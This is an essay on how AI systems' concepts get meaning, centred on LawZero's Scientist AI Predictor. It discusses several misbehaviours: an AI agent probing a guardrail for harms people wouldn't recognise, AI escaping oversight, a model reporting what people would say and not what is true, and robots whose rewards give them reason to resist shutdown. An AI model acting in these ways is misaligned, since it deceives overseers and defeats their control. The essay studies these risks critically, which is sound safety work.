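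Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, tested whether researchers can detect such changes in language models. They looked at how a model's vectors for words related to "break", "cut", "run" and "play" cluster. In one experiment, they damaged these clusters in a small Llama model by training it on sentences that defined every one of the words as "to go to an aquarium". With stronger training, the distances between the vectors became more nearly equal, which the researchers call concept collapse. Their most sensitive measure detected even the milder changes.

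In a separate experiment, Ashoff and Rodu compared 30 checkpoints from the ordinary training of OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published its parameters at many stages. The clusters changed inconsistently during the long first stage of training. In the second stage, they kept changing while each training step still altered the parameters a lot, then settled as the steps became smaller. These changes were not a collapse, but they mean that a label someone attached to part of the model early in training could have become inaccurate later.

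The method can't show whether any given label is still correct. It records the overall shape of the cloud of vectors but not which word is at which point. If the vectors for "left" and "right" changed places, the result would be the same.

### Checking a named unit

Defenders of named units can reply that a name at least makes errors measurable. Anyone can compare the output of a "pedestrian" unit with people's labels for new photographs. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides standard tasks for such comparisons. In an ordinary network, an inspector would first have to find which direction represents pedestrians, if any single direction does.

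This is an advantage, and the check can take little work. If a unit misses 5% of pedestrians, the chance that 59 random photographs of pedestrians reveal no mistake is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For a unit that misses 1%, the same confidence takes 299 photographs. But random photographs are a poor way to find a shortcut. If nearly all the pedestrians in the sample are crossing at red lights, a unit that detects red lights will pass. A few photographs of pedestrians at green lights would expose the mistake, but only if someone has thought of that confusion.

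Engineers would have to repeat the check after any further training that could affect the unit. They would also need a separate test for leakage, because a comparison with yes-or-no labels would count both 0.91 and 0.97 as correct scores for "has wings".

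## Natural-language statements as the basic units

The network never processes the label on a concept unit, which is there for people to read. Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal non-profit LawZero, makes the label part of the input. Its basic units are statements in ordinary language that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded LawZero, hopes such a system will give honest answers about the world without having goals of its own.

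Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe its central component, a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. Training moves this estimate towards

*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*),

where *Dₙ* is a set of *n* training records and *P*₀ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that could, for example, favour simple causal explanations. *Pₙ*, the posterior, is what an ideal reasoner with that prior would believe after seeing the records.

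Using whole statements avoids the difficulty that Schank and Wierzbicka faced, because nobody has to define "kill" in simpler terms before the system can use it. But there are infinitely many statements, so the network can't have a separate component for each one. The statements are units of the mathematical model that the network approximates. The Predictor's internal representation of rain in Montreal may be as hard to find as it would be in any language model.

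### Facts and claims

Much of what people write is false, and some of it, such as "Hello!", is neither true nor false. The design therefore turns every source into a record of something that happened. Most records are communication acts, which record that someone said something, along with the source, place and date. "Hello!" becomes the true statement that a particular person said "Hello!". Factual records describe the world directly, and Bengio and colleagues use them only for measurements, program outputs and proven statements. They call this sorting contextualization.

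Their main example comes from the Flat Earth Society, which claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is always accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The record shows only that the society made this claim. Whether the Earth accelerates upwards is a separate statement with an unknown truth value, and the Predictor should give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio added that it wouldn't matter if many people said the Earth was flat, because a better explanation would be that they belong to a group with false beliefs.

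The boundary between facts and claims is less clear than the example suggests. The paper's example of a fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is not a measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, whereas the paper treats scientific theories that people have communicated as claims. Someone has to draw this line, and mistakes matter because the Predictor has to treat every factual record as true. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

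### The Explainer

If the Predictor were trained only on communication acts, it might learn only to predict what people say. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for the records, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed *x*, the Explainer must also propose "*x* is true". Training therefore forces the Predictor to assign a probability to the claim itself, even on subjects where nobody has recorded the truth.

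Suppose a warehouse log records that Ann wrote, "The loading bay is clear at noon." An operator asks whether the delivery robot will hit someone if it crosses the bay then. Let *z* be the statement that the bay is clear at noon. If the Predictor gives *z* a probability of 0.7, and puts the risk of a collision at 0.01 if *z* is true and 0.2 if it is false, the overall risk is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067.

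A system that treated Ann's statement as fact would have answered 0.01. Real questions involve many unobserved statements, so the Explainer samples several small sets of them and the system averages the results. The system can also show the operator which statements it used.

Bengio and colleagues expect the best explanations to rely heavily on factual statements. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of people have written about it, whereas a theory limited to the writing itself would need a separate explanation for each text.

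### Where a statement gets its meaning

A statement such as "The loading bay is clear" may not have its English meaning inside the system, even though it is easy to read. Bengio and colleagues accept this, writing that the meaning of a factual statement "is fixed by its role in the surrounding network of constraints". This theory of meaning is use-based and closer to holism than to Fodor's atomism.

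The process that should fix a statement's meaning is called semantic anchoring. A statement has to fit its paraphrases and translations, the statements it implies or contradicts, relevant measurements, and what people in different places and periods have claimed. If the Predictor gave the statement a different meaning, that meaning might fit a few of these, but generally not all of them.

The argument depends on simplicity. The same words name both the fact and the content of the claim, so one rule, that people often say things because those things are true, can explain a huge number of records. Suppose the variable named "The bay is clear" stood for the bay being wet. The rule would need an exception for Ann's log entry and every similar remark. If describing the exception took 20 extra bits, and the prior halved the probability for each bit, this reading would start out about a million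 (2²⁰) times less likely than the ordinary one.

Using natural-language statements as the basic units handles Newman's relabelling problem better than a network of anonymous units can, because swapping two meanings would break the link between facts and people's words. But English has no special role, since the Predictor could learn just as well if codes like McDermott's replaced every word in the data. The Predictor is connected to the world through the records, some of which originate in instruments. This makes it slightly better grounded than Harnad's learner with the Chinese-Chinese dictionary, although the thermometer readings also reach it as sentences.

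Anchoring may leave a statement ambiguous, so Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to have semantic coverage, meaning that it does not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data logically require it. Ann might have meant that the bay was empty, or only that it had no vehicles in it. Suppose the risk of a collision is 0.01 if she meant it was empty and 0.3 if she meant only that it had no vehicles. If the Predictor gives the no-vehicles reading a probability of 0.4, the risk is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.126, and a safety check that blocked anything above 0.05 would stop the robot. If the Predictor gave that reading a probability of only 0.01, the risk would be about 0.013, and the robot would go ahead.

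The paper assumes, without proving it, that a Predictor trained with enough data and computing power would have semantic coverage for the kinds of statement that matter. The main support for this assumption is that existing language models already handle meaning well, and that a Predictor should be able to learn whatever they learn. Bengio and colleagues admit that skill with language doesn't by itself guarantee that a factual statement refers to what it should. Their argument for the Predictor's accuracy assumes semantic coverage, so it can't also be evidence that the statements have their intended meanings.

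### What is true and what people would say

The hardest misreading to exclude is one that makes the Predictor report what people would say instead of what is true. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the system itself represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence.

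Suppose the camera in the loading bay has frozen on an image of an empty floor, but the system detects a truck there through a weight sensor. A direct translator would report the truck, while a human simulator would report that the bay is clear, because someone watching the screen would think so. If people label the training examples, both score perfectly when the labels are right, but the simulator scores better when they are wrong.

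Bengio and colleagues reply that their design lets people ask about the fact and the claim separately. The system must also reason through explicit statements, and its answer depends partly on the probabilities the Predictor assigns to them. Training would penalise a rationale that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion, because such a rationale would break the rules of probability.

A Predictor could satisfy all of this and still treat "*x* is true" as "well-informed people would say that *x*". It would distinguish Ann's claim from the state of the bay, since well-informed people might disagree with Ann. It would also correctly judge that the Earth is not flat. Simplicity is less help against this misreading than against swapping "clear" and "wet", because this misreading is a single rule that needs no list of exceptions.

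Measurements that contradict popular opinion can expose the misreading of a statement as a claim about what people say. Suppose the intended reading gives each such measurement a probability of 0.9 and the misreading gives it 0.1. Each measurement then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended reading by 9, and ten multiply them by 9¹⁰, or nearly 3.5 billion. This is an advantage over training on human ratings alone. But nobody has direct measurements of people's intentions, or of whether an untried plan would harm someone. On those subjects, the network's judgement depends on whether it applies the meaning it learned from measurements or falls back on what people say. An ideal reasoner with a prior for simplicity would prefer a single meaning throughout, but a trained network only approximates that reasoner.

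Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using diagrams of how a system's training environment affects its picture of the world. They show that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback in training gives a system an incentive to answer honestly. However, developers can give reliably correct feedback only where they know the answer or can check it.

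LawZero doesn't claim to have solved the problem. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that the system might know things and not reveal them, but that people could trust it when it was highly confident. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that the network's hidden layers could contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. The promise about confident answers holds only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and it assumes that a statement means the same thing to the person asking and to the Predictor. When asked at the talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the unobserved statements would drift.

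### Misreadings that add up to harm

One planned use of the Predictor is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause a specified harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could do this safely even if it misread some statements. Misreading "the bay is clear" once might cause an accident, but the harms they have in mind, such as an AI escaping human oversight, would require many wrong safety judgements that all helped the same plan. They argue that very few Predictors would make such a pattern of mistakes while otherwise fitting the data, and that training would not favour those few, because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

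They express this as a bound,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound follows easily from the definitions, so the argument depends on *C* and *R* being small, and nobody can compute either in practice.

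To suggest how small *R* might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

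Without independence, though, *R* could be far larger, and misreadings are a likely source of linked mistakes. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 treats "harm" as "harm that people would recognise", so it misses gradual psychological damage in all 10,000 messages. The share is then at least 10⁻⁴. Every safety question depends on the meaning of "harm", and the design relies on the network carrying what it learns about a word from one sentence to the next, which lets it understand new statements but would also spread the mistake.

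According to the paper's appendix, its estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the Predictor can change a lot with little increase in its loss. Misreadings of unobserved statements could be such errors, since no record directly contradicts them. Bengio and colleagues expect coordinated misreadings to clash with paraphrases, implications and contradictions. That is a good reason to expect a misreading applied to only some statements to increase the loss, but one that applies the same rule everywhere could pass every consistency check.

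Such a misreading could be dangerous without being aimed at harm, because an AI agent trying to get past the guardrail could supply the coordination by looking for actions that people wouldn't recognise as harmful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described the general danger of a clever agent finding questions that the guardrail gets wrong. One proposed remedy is for the guardrail to estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This would work for uncertain answers, but a consistent misreading could produce confident ones. The paper leaves deliberately misleading queries outside its safety argument.

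The definition of danger creates another gap. The theorem counts a Predictor as dangerous only if, according to the ideal posterior *Pₙ*, deploying it would raise the probability of harm too much. If "harm" had too narrow a meaning in *Pₙ*, a Predictor that matched *Pₙ* perfectly would still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior would account for all the relevant hazards.

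### Tests of the meanings

Bengio and colleagues say that their assumptions about meaning need testing in any working system. They suggest inspecting samples of the Explainer's statements and running several tests that compare the Predictor's answers to related questions. The examples below use the loading bay, and the last column is about a Predictor that reports what well-informed people would say.

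| Proposed test | Example | Would it expose that misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs of fact and claim | "The bay is clear" and "Ann wrote that the bay is clear" | No, since well-informed people can doubt Ann |
| Paraphrase | "The bay is clear" and "There is nothing in the bay" | No |
| Translation | The same statement in English and French | Only if English and French speakers disagree about it |
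| Contradiction and entailment | "The bay is clear and dry" must not be more probable than "The bay is clear" | Only where people's opinions are inconsistent |
| New subjects | Asking for the truth on a subject known mostly from people's claims | Yes, if testers can find out the truth independently |

These tests would catch many other faults, including a Predictor that treated everything it read as true. To catch one that reports what people would say instead of what is true, testers could hold back measurements that overturned a common belief and check whether the Predictor's answers matched the measurements or the belief. Bengio suggested in the talk that tests could check whether statements mean what they would mean to an ordinary language model. That would detect drift in meaning, but if the language model reports what people would say, the comparison would reward the Predictor for doing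 the same.

No results for the Predictor seem to have appeared yet. The papers on LawZero's research page include overviews of the design and a study of existing language models, but no test of a Predictor trained on contextualized data. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

Experiments on ordinary language models give some indirect evidence that the networks represent something close to truth, at least on questions whose answers people know. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which studies whether directions for truth stay consistent when statements are logically transformed, reports that probes for truth can generalise reasonably well with little supervision. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers a method that would suit the Predictor. The method tests whether a single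 hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1, can account for a model's responses to many questions that depend on the same fact.

Evidence on whether tags keep claims separate from facts is less encouraging. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false documents that opened with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models easily recognised the warnings when asked about them, but training still made them more likely to believe the contents. Clear signs of falsehood weakened the beliefs only when the claims were egregious. Telling a model during training to pretend that the information was true did prevent the belief, so how a tag frames a claim may matter a great deal. These models had already learned from untagged text, whereas the Predictor would see tags from the beginning.

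*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found that a model's answer about a fact can also be a poor guide to how the model uses that fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful ones. When asked directly, the eight models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a game that required choices based on the same facts, training on the false documents made choices that fit the false answers only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common. The models' choices also shifted towards the false answer on facts they still got right when asked directly. Testing the Predictor would therefore mean checking both which actions the guardrail blocks and whether the statements behind those decisions are true.

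## Whether grounding changes what a system does

An engineer can test which actions a guardrail blocks without knowing what its statements mean. If it blocks the right ones, it may not matter for safety whether the statements refer to the world or only seem to. A designer who wants grounded units for safety presumably expects them to change what a system does, but there is a general argument that they can't.

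### The argument from behavioural equivalence

The argument has four steps:

1. What a system does depends only on how it is organised now and what inputs it receives.
2. Either that organisation and those inputs settle whether the system's units have intrinsic content, or something further does, such as the system's history or whether it is conscious.
3. If something further settles it, two systems could behave alike in every situation although only one of them had content.
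4. If organisation and inputs settle it, then they are what matters for safety, and "grounded" is only a name for some kinds of organisation.

Engineers who already have a full description of a system's organisation and inputs therefore learn nothing more about its behaviour from being told that it is grounded.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think that some language models refer to the world, accept that two systems can behave identically but differ in content. On their view, as on other historical theories, an untrained model whose random parameters happened to match a trained one's would refer to nothing. They also imagine two models that learn to predict text. Only one then learns from human ratings, but by coincidence they end up with the same parameters. The model without ratings would lack whatever reference the ratings gave the other, though nobody could tell the two apart by talking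 to them or inspecting their parameters.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a little further training would start to ground the random model. If it already gave answers that raters liked, this training would hardly change its parameters, so it would gain reference while behaving almost as before. Grindrod objected in 2024 that such a marginal procedure could hardly determine whether a model's outputs have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the quality of a model's outputs is a separate issue from their intrinsic meaning. With this reply they protect their theory, but they also concede that reference isn't what makes these models capable.

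The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks. "Fragile" is also only a name for certain arrangements of molecules, but someone loading a van needs to know which boxes are fragile, even without understanding the chemistry. No engineer can work out what a network will do by reading its billions of parameters, so a word that identified the well-behaved networks would be useful even if it named nothing beyond the parameters themselves.

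The claim about behaviour also has a gap, because a robot's organisation and inputs determine which commands it sends to its wheels, but not what happens when it moves. Suppose two identical delivery robots receive the same picture of an empty loading bay, one from a working camera and the other from a camera that froze an hour ago. Both drive forward, and only the robot with the frozen camera hits someone. They differ in their connection to the world, which is part of what people mean by grounding. But an engineer can check that connection without a theory of content, by waving at the camera and seeing whether the picture changes.

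### The soprano and the thermostat

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and he thought that any theory on which meaning makes no causal difference "can be rejected at the outset". *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words may mean something, but the glass would break even if they meant nothing. The "danger" unit seems to work the brakes in the same way, since a 1 in the right memory cell closes a circuit whatever the 1 stands for.

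Philosophers know this as a version of the problem of mental causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that most philosophers no longer believe in immaterial minds but still have to explain how mental properties could be causally relevant to what a body does. The problem is especially difficult if content depends on a system's surroundings. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* gives the example of someone who puts a bucket over a fire because they believe the water in it is frozen. A physical twin on a planet with a different liquid that seems like water would not be thinking about water, but would presumably put the bucket over the fire too.

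Dretske's solution was to distinguish two kinds of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with a thermostat that turns on the heating when a house falls below 68°F. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever someone did to connect the thermostat to the heater instead of the washing machine. Dretske placed content among the structuring causes. If a robot has learned to brake, its "danger" unit controls the brakes because the unit indicated hazards during training. What the unit means would then help explain why it stops the robot instead of switching on the headlights.

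Ludwig objects that, on Dretske's theory, the unit gets the function of indicating hazards only when it gains control of the brakes, so that function can't explain how it gained control. The explanation is that the unit had already been indicating hazards before it represented anything. Someone could reply that the unit's content at least points to this history, but Ludwig asks why people wouldn't then simply cite the history.

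Ludwig also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted them may do nothing, return the insult or start plotting revenge, depending on what else they believe and want. Similarly, a unit that became connected to the brakes through learning might later cause the robot to sound its horn or choose another street, and its history with the brakes would not explain either action.

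The point about timing isn't a serious problem for an engineer, because the training record is just as useful whether or not it counts as content. The point about varied effects is more serious, because an engineer can't infer much from a unit's good record at braking about how it will affect route planning.

### History as evidence

A system's history can still help predict what it will do in untested situations. Suppose two robots have each stopped correctly in 1,000 tests. The first learned from collisions in many kinds of simulated street, while the second memorised the 1,000 test scenes. Anyone who knew this would trust only the first in a new town.

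The two robots are organised differently, so their case doesn't refute the argument from behavioural equivalence. If their networks were identical, they would respond to the new town in the same way, whatever their histories. Learning that continues after release doesn't refute the argument either. When silent electric scooters appear, a robot that still learns from its collisions will adapt and an otherwise identical one will not, but the ability to keep learning is part of how the first robot is organised now.

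Lancaster University's *The Status of Folk Psychology 2* quotes the philosopher Stephen Stich's claim that a human being and an exact replica would share every psychological property. If so, content that depends on history or surroundings has no place in a scientific explanation of behaviour. One of Stich's examples was an industrial robot performing its millionth weld. A replica built that morning would move its arm in the same way, but the weld would be its first. On this view, "refers to danger" may be a correct description of a representation but, like "millionth", play no part in explaining what the system does.

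A maintenance engineer would still want to know how many welds a robot has made, because after a million its joints are probably worn. The wear makes the arm slip, but the number of welds is easier to look up. Training history is similarly useful as evidence about a network's internal organisation, which nobody can yet read directly.

Stich's scepticism went beyond history. According to Wallis, his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* argued that cognitive science should not use content to explain behaviour. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich admits that his current position is less than clear. He also recalls the book's account of how people ordinarily describe one another's beliefs, in which such descriptions are vague, vary with context, and depend partly on how similar the two people's outlooks are. This similarity matters for AI because an operator may find it natural to call a unit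 "danger" mainly because the robot has so far behaved much as a person would.

In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a good theory of content for neural networks should, among other things, help people predict what will happen when they change a network's internal states. This standard could answer the scepticism. Suppose two engineers know which images activate a unit, but only one also has a theory of content that implies the unit refers to hazards. If that engineer predicts more accurately what the robot does when someone switches the unit on, the theory has given them useful information about how the robot is organised.

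### From sensory icons to symbols

Even if content has no effect of its own, the training that produces it may greatly change a system's organisation. Harnad's 1990 proposal for grounding symbols shows what such training could add. It begins with icons, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. A system can compare icons to judge how alike two things look. But icons blend into one another, and every view of a horse produces a different one, so the system can't identify horses from icons alone.

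To identify horses, a system needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things. Harnad uses the names of such categories as elementary symbols and builds definitions from them, such as that of "zebra".

In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a 2025 exchange with a chatbot, Harnad defines a category by action, as a set of things that a system has to do "THIS and not THAT" with, for example approaching them or fleeing. He counts connecting words with their referents as part of linguistic ability, so in his view a system that can only converse has not fully mastered language. He is also unimpressed by "hybrid" systems that add a language model to a robot with some grounding of its own, and compares them to a toddler with a dictionary.

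On this account, grounding changes behaviour by definition, because a system counts as grounded only if it can do these things. But that makes "grounded" a name for a set of abilities, as expected from the last step of the argument. The account also leaves open whether the abilities guarantee reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on recordings of what people sense and how they move. They expect it would speak more convincingly than a text-trained model, because the recordings contain more information about the structure of the world. But it would have learned only from people's dealings with the world, not its own, so its sensorimotor grounding would not by itself make its states refer to anything.

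A robotic body can likewise change what a system does without changing what its language model refers to. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into simple actions for a separate controller, and nobody trains the language model on whether the actions succeed. SayCan can fetch things, which no chatbot can do alone, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory its language model refers to the same things as before. RT-2 and OpenVLA are different because their developers took models already trained on text or images and trained them further to control a robot. This training plausibly gives the models' internal states new functions that depend on physical success. It also changes their parameters, so the same training may affect both what the models refer to and what they do.

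### Machines with bodily needs

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) propose robots that have something to lose. The robots would be built from soft materials with many sensors and would regulate their own condition, much as living things survive through homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as body temperature within safe limits. They suggest that this could help a machine cope with a wider range of environments and give it an equivalent of feelings, which it could use to evaluate its own behaviour.

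A need provides a standard of success that doesn't depend on human ratings. If the delivery robot mistakes a dead socket for a charging point, it will run out of power whatever anyone thinks. But a need grounds only the concepts that are relevant to meeting it. A robot that learned about danger by protecting its own body would probably end up with a unit that meant danger to itself, when its designers wanted one that meant danger to people. It would learn to treat a concrete post as far more important to avoid than a small child, who could hardly damage it. Man and Damasio suggest linking a machine's feelings to those of others. That might help, but the robot would have to detect people's feelings reliably, and its own needs would not give it a way to do so.

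Giving a system bodily needs would deliberately build in self-preservation from the start. Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as an overarching goal. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that it tends to appear in capable goal-directed systems anyway, because it is useful for almost any goal.

How much reason such a robot had to avoid being switched off would depend on the details. Suppose its discomfort is *D* = (0.8 − *b*)², where *b* is the battery's charge and 0.8 is the ideal. At a charge of 0.2, its discomfort is 0.36. If training rewards every fall in discomfort and penalises every rise by the same amount, the rewards over *n* steps add up to

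(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*Dₙ*₋₁ − *Dₙ*) = *D*₀ − *Dₙ*.

A robot that charges from 0.2 to 0.8 earns a reward of 0.36 and can gain nothing more by staying on. If it is switched off before charging, it misses that reward. If training instead gave one point for each hour at a comfortable charge, the robot would lose up to eight points whenever it was switched off for eight hours. Rewarding relief therefore gives a robot less reason to resist shutdown than rewarding comfort does, although a trained network might not learn to pursue exactly what its designers rewarded.

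### An agent that learned its words by acting

A clean test of whether grounding changes behaviour would start with two identical networks, ground only one, and give both the same new tasks. Milano and Nolfi made a related comparison in 2026 between language models and an agent that had learned to follow instructions in a simulated grid. But they compared vectors, not behaviour, and did not test the language models on tasks such as finding a blue key.

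Milano and Nolfi found that the agent and the language models largely matched in which instructions they represented as most alike. The match was weaker on a second measure. They rotated the agent's vectors to fit each model's vectors as closely as possible, then scored the remaining mismatch, with 0 for a perfect fit and about 1 for random vectors. Three language models scored roughly 0.75 to 0.80. BLIP, an image-and-caption model that had done almost as well as those three on the first measure, scored above 0.85. Learning by acting had therefore led the agent to group instructions similarly to the language models but arrange them rather differently overall.

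Milano and Nolfi's agent learned by copying the recorded actions of a program that could already carry out every instruction, though they describe it as learning through direct interaction with its environment. It received no reward for reaching the key. Training therefore selected its internal states for predicting the program's next action. On a theory that ties content to success, this makes the agent more like a language model than like a robot that learns from its own collisions.

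### Training by consequences

Theories that tie content to success in the world favour letting a system act and keeping whatever works. Bengio and colleagues forbid this in training the Predictor, the network at the centre of Scientist AI. Its training may not reward, penalise, rank or select versions of the network based on the real, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers. Engineers therefore cannot use reinforcement learning based on outcomes in the world, or even choose between saved versions by how accurate each was after release.

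That check can do harm because a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a loading bay will close at noon. One version of the Predictor correctly outputs 0.3, the manager does nothing, and the average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Another version outputs 0.9, which alarms the manager, who closes the bay every time, so the error is 0.1² = 0.01. Engineers who kept the more accurate version would be selecting it for its influence on the manager. Over many rounds, such choices could favour networks that steer events to make them predictable.

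Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They think training on human ratings makes it worse, because it rewards answers for their effects on the raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière's most straightforward case for reference in language models relies on the same kind of training. If both are right, such training can connect a model's internal states to the facts and also teach it to influence people.

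However, removing consequences from training doesn't guarantee that a system will have no goals. Milano and Nolfi's agent wasn't rewarded for reaching the key, but it learned to fetch it because the program it copied did so. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that language models may acquire human drives by imitating human writing. They propose having the Predictor treat expressions of goals as evidence to be explained. For goals that arise inside the network without any reward, they rely on their argument that coordinated errors would be rare.

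### Whether prediction can ground content

The conflict would largely disappear if success at prediction could ground content by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that it can in limited domains such as board games. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs.

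The case for reference is stronger for the Predictor than for an ordinary text-trained model, because the Predictor's data would include measurements from many instruments. Suppose six instruments report whether a truck is in the loading bay, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. An internal state that copied one instrument would match any other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A state that followed the majority of five would be right about the truck 99% of the time and match the sixth instrument 89% of the time. Training the network to predict readings would therefore favour a state that tracked the truck over one that tracked a single instrument. By Millikan's reasoning, the state would mean that a truck is there, since the truck's presence explains why the predictions succeed.

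A critic could say that the state means only that most instruments report a truck. If fog made all six miss it, the state would also indicate no truck, and its prediction of the readings would count as a success. A robot that drove into the bay would hit the truck. But a network can learn of the collision only through another reading, perhaps from a bump sensor, and a record of another robot's accident could provide the same information. The main difference is that training a robot on its own collisions rewards states that help it avoid trucks, while training the Predictor rewards states that help it predict the instruments' readings.

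Bengio and colleagues allow the Predictor to learn about consequences in this indirect way. It must be able to answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened in the world. The results of using its answers may also enter a later dataset as ordinary records, as long as nobody uses them to reward one version of the Predictor over another.

Designers could also train a small hazard detector on simulated collisions, freeze it, and add its readings to the Predictor's data. The detector would have a history of success in the world, but nothing would have rewarded the Predictor for steering events. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the parts of such a combined system might get their content in different ways. The Predictor's statements about hazards might therefore refer to hazards themselves or only to the detector's readings. Its designers would also have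 to decide whether the Predictor must treat those readings as measurements that are true or as claims that might be false.

Failing to refer to the world might not make the Predictor less useful. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have some kinds of competence about the world, including understanding, without internal states directed at it. If so, the ban on training by consequences might do little harm to the Predictor's performance in ordinary use. The harm would be greatest in cases like the fog, where every record is wrong in the same way and only an event in the bay can reveal the truck.

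## Whether grounded concepts make goals easier to set

LawZero designed the Predictor to have no goals, but most AI agents have them, and a goal has to be about something. An operator who tells a delivery robot to keep people safe wants it to protect the people in the loading bay, not to change a number in its memory. The robot can pursue that goal only if something inside it refers to those people, so it seems natural to attach the goal to a grounded unit.

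### Telling a machine to make diamonds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, illustrated the difficulty with an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The example avoids ethical questions because diamond has a simple physical description, in which each carbon atom is bonded to four others. An engineer could write a program that counts such atoms in a description of the world. But a learning agent builds its own description, in which nothing comes labeled "carbon".

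If the agent's model tracks protons, neutrons and electrons, a carbon atom is a pattern in that model, a nucleus with six protons. A program that identified carbon by looking for nuclei with exactly twelve particles would miss carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon. If the model is a neural network, the engineer may not even know whether anything in it corresponds to a proton. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world. The engineer has to find the subject of the goal in an ontology that the engineer didn't create, which researchers call the ontology identification problem.

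Hand-written primitives seem to avoid the search, because the designer writes both the ontology and the goal, as Hu does with Initial Weights. This works only while the agent keeps its original ontology.

### When the agent replaces its model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a problem that can arise when an agent adopts a better model. If its goal refers to states in the old model, the goal may have no definite meaning in the new one, and the agent can't plan until the goal is reinterpreted. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it. An agent that could never replace its model would avoid the crisis but keep the model's original mistakes.

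One possible procedure translates each new state back into the old ones. Suppose a diamond-making agent starts with a model in which pure carbon is either diamond, worth 1 per gram, or graphite, worth 0. It then learns how carbon atoms fit together and discovers a third arrangement, lonsdaleite, a hexagonal crystal that occurs in some meteorites. Its atoms also have four carbon neighbours each. If P(*s* | *s′*) is the probability that the new state *s′* should count as the old state *s*, then

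value(*s′*) = Σ P(*s* | *s′*) × value(*s*).

| New state | Counts as diamond | Counts as graphite | Value per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic crystal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat sheets | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hexagonal crystal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the agent has enough energy to make either 100 grams of cubic crystal or 200 grams of hexagonal crystal, the cubic crystal is worth 100 and the hexagonal crystal is worth 200 × 0.6 = 120, so it makes the hexagonal kind. If the 0.6 were 0.4, the hexagonal crystal would be worth only 80, and the agent would make the cubic kind, which jewellers sell as diamond.

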